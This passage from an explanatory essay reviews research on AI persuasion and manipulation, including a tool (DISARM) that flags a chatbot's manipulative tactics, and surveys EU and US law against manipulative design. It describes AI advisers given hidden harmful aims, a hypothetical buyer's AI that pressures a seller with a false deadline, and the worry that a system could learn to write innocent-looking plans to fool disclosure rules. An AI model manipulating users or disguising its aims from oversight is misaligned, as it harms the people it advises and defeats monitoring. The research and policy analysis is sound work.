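The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen with real money. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary person and lost nothing by following bad advice. The researchers also decided which option was best, although a real customer might have good reasons to want the expensive fitness tracker. Participants made many harmful choices even after using the helpful assistant, so some may have been changing their answers casually.

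An assistant may also use persuasive techniques without being told to. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) generated conversations between five models and simulated users who wanted information or advice. Of the models' 7,657 replies, 7,654 contained at least one technique on the researchers' list, as did 63.4 per cent of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

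The most common technique was the logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9 per cent of the models' replies. Encouragement and evidence were also common. Much of this is rational persuasion or ordinary kindness, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Human replies were more likely to use threats, time pressure and appeals to negative emotion. Framing, which appeared in 34.3 per cent of the models' replies, is more troubling because wording can determine a person's decision without their realising it, as in the case of the ninety-year-old patient. But the audit used simulated users, so it measures which techniques models use, not how much they influence people.

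The audit does show why asking "Is this AI trying to persuade me?" is a poor defence, since the answer would be yes for almost every reply, including good advice.

### Tools that expose manipulative tactics

A more useful warning would tell the target which sentence to distrust and why. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat window that does this. They gave an AI adviser hidden, harmful aims, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of the 488 participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, which interrupted after the adviser's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative.

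From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and what aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the adviser's aim, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

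This result is much better than the "Sponsored" label's, though the studies measured different things. DISARM connects a particular sentence to its aim, whereas a label on a book identifies the product. Someone who tried an early version said the tags explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

But before each reply, the adviser wrote a plan stating its tactic and aim. DISARM read this plan, which the workshop owner would not see. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. An AI classifier agreed with the judges barely better than chance, so the researchers abandoned that approach.

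Better classifiers might solve part of this problem, but the philosophers' disagreements suggest that part will remain. On Klenk's account, whether the £240,000 bid is manipulative depends on why the AI made it, which a classifier could not determine from the words alone. Regulators could perhaps make the buyer's AI disclose its plans, but a system trained under that rule might learn to write innocent-looking ones.

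It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the tags. The people who saw them were also given a general warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and some may have been embarrassed to admit it had changed their minds. Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest adviser, so Smith and colleagues could not measure how often the tool would lead people to reject good advice. If it had flagged the remark about the leaking roof, the owner might have ignored the most useful thing the AI told her.

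Distrust didn't always lead to resistance either. DISARM lowered people's trust in the adviser's intentions more than it lowered their stated willingness to follow its advice. Of the messages people sent while using DISARM, 40.5 per cent carried on the conversation, 28.4 per cent disputed what the adviser had said, and 4.6 per cent challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues worry that such a tool could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Ending the conversation may protect a seller better than arguing with the AI more alertly.

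### Where the law draws the line

If people can't reliably protect themselves, the law could restrict what persuaders do. Legislators have mostly avoided defining manipulation, but the wording of each rule implies a view of why manipulation is wrong.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

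The ban's wording is close to the view that manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. Subliminal techniques bypass it, and impairing an informed decision resembles the interference that Hanna and Renzo describe. The ban covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of a technique, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove intent, although the word "purposefully" may bring back some of that difficulty.

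The Act uses a threshold of significant harm to decide which manipulation is serious enough to ban. No philosopher's definition of manipulation includes such a threshold. An £80,000 loss would plausibly meet it, since the Act's recitals mention damage to financial interests. The book chatbot almost certainly would not, because steering someone towards a randomly chosen novel does her little harm. An AI that took a few pounds from each of a million customers would be a harder case. The Act refers to harm to groups as well as individuals, but a regulator would have to show that many small losses add up to the kind of harm the Act covers.

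Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article treats manipulation as one way of impairing a decision, whether or not the decision turns out badly. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by EU consumer or data-protection law.

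In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks. Users could buy a checkmark that suggested X had meaningfully verified who they were. The case concerned a false impression, which is much easier to prove than manipulation without deception.

The Commission proposed a broader rule, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It is not yet law, as the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to consider it. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), one target is the false claim that a product has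 almost sold out, which presses people into purchases they might not otherwise make. The workshop AI's false deadline applies the same kind of pressure.

The proposal combines this general ban with a blacklist of designs that would always be unfair. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, which partly addresses the worry that an AI will invent tactics faster than legislators can name them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power but want it to cover offline practices too. They also note that the proposal recognises that vulnerability can arise from a person's circumstances, and not just from belonging to a category such as the elderly. This broader view is relevant to a persuader that looks for the moment when a particular person is weakest.

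According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal restricts personalised advertising only if it targets minors or uses sensitive data, although the Commission's own impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces might fill part of this gap, but whether it covers a chatbot's choice of arguments, as well as its buttons and timers, depends on how courts interpret "online interfaces".

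American federal law has no general ban on manipulation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* explains that designs which manipulate without deceiving are harder to prosecute. The Commission can call them unfair, but it must then show that they cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh it. The second requirement resembles the permissive view, since a defendant can argue that the customer should have protected herself. The dark-pattern experiments are evidence against that argument, because people who were trying to protect their privacy often failed.

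The Commission's largest recent case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The Commission had accused Amazon of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. The case concerned hidden terms and obstruction, which also worked well in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments. It is less useful as a guide to cases where a customer understood the terms perfectly and agreed because an AI had talked her into it.

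Most of these rules would give the workshop owner limited help even if her building were in the right country. Consumer law mainly protects people who buy from businesses, and she is selling to one, perhaps as a business herself. The AI Act fits her case best because it doesn't depend on whether she is buying or selling, but she would have to show that the AI had impaired her judgement and not merely out-argued her. A fine paid to a regulator would not return her workshop, so to get it back she would need a court to decide that her consent was invalid.
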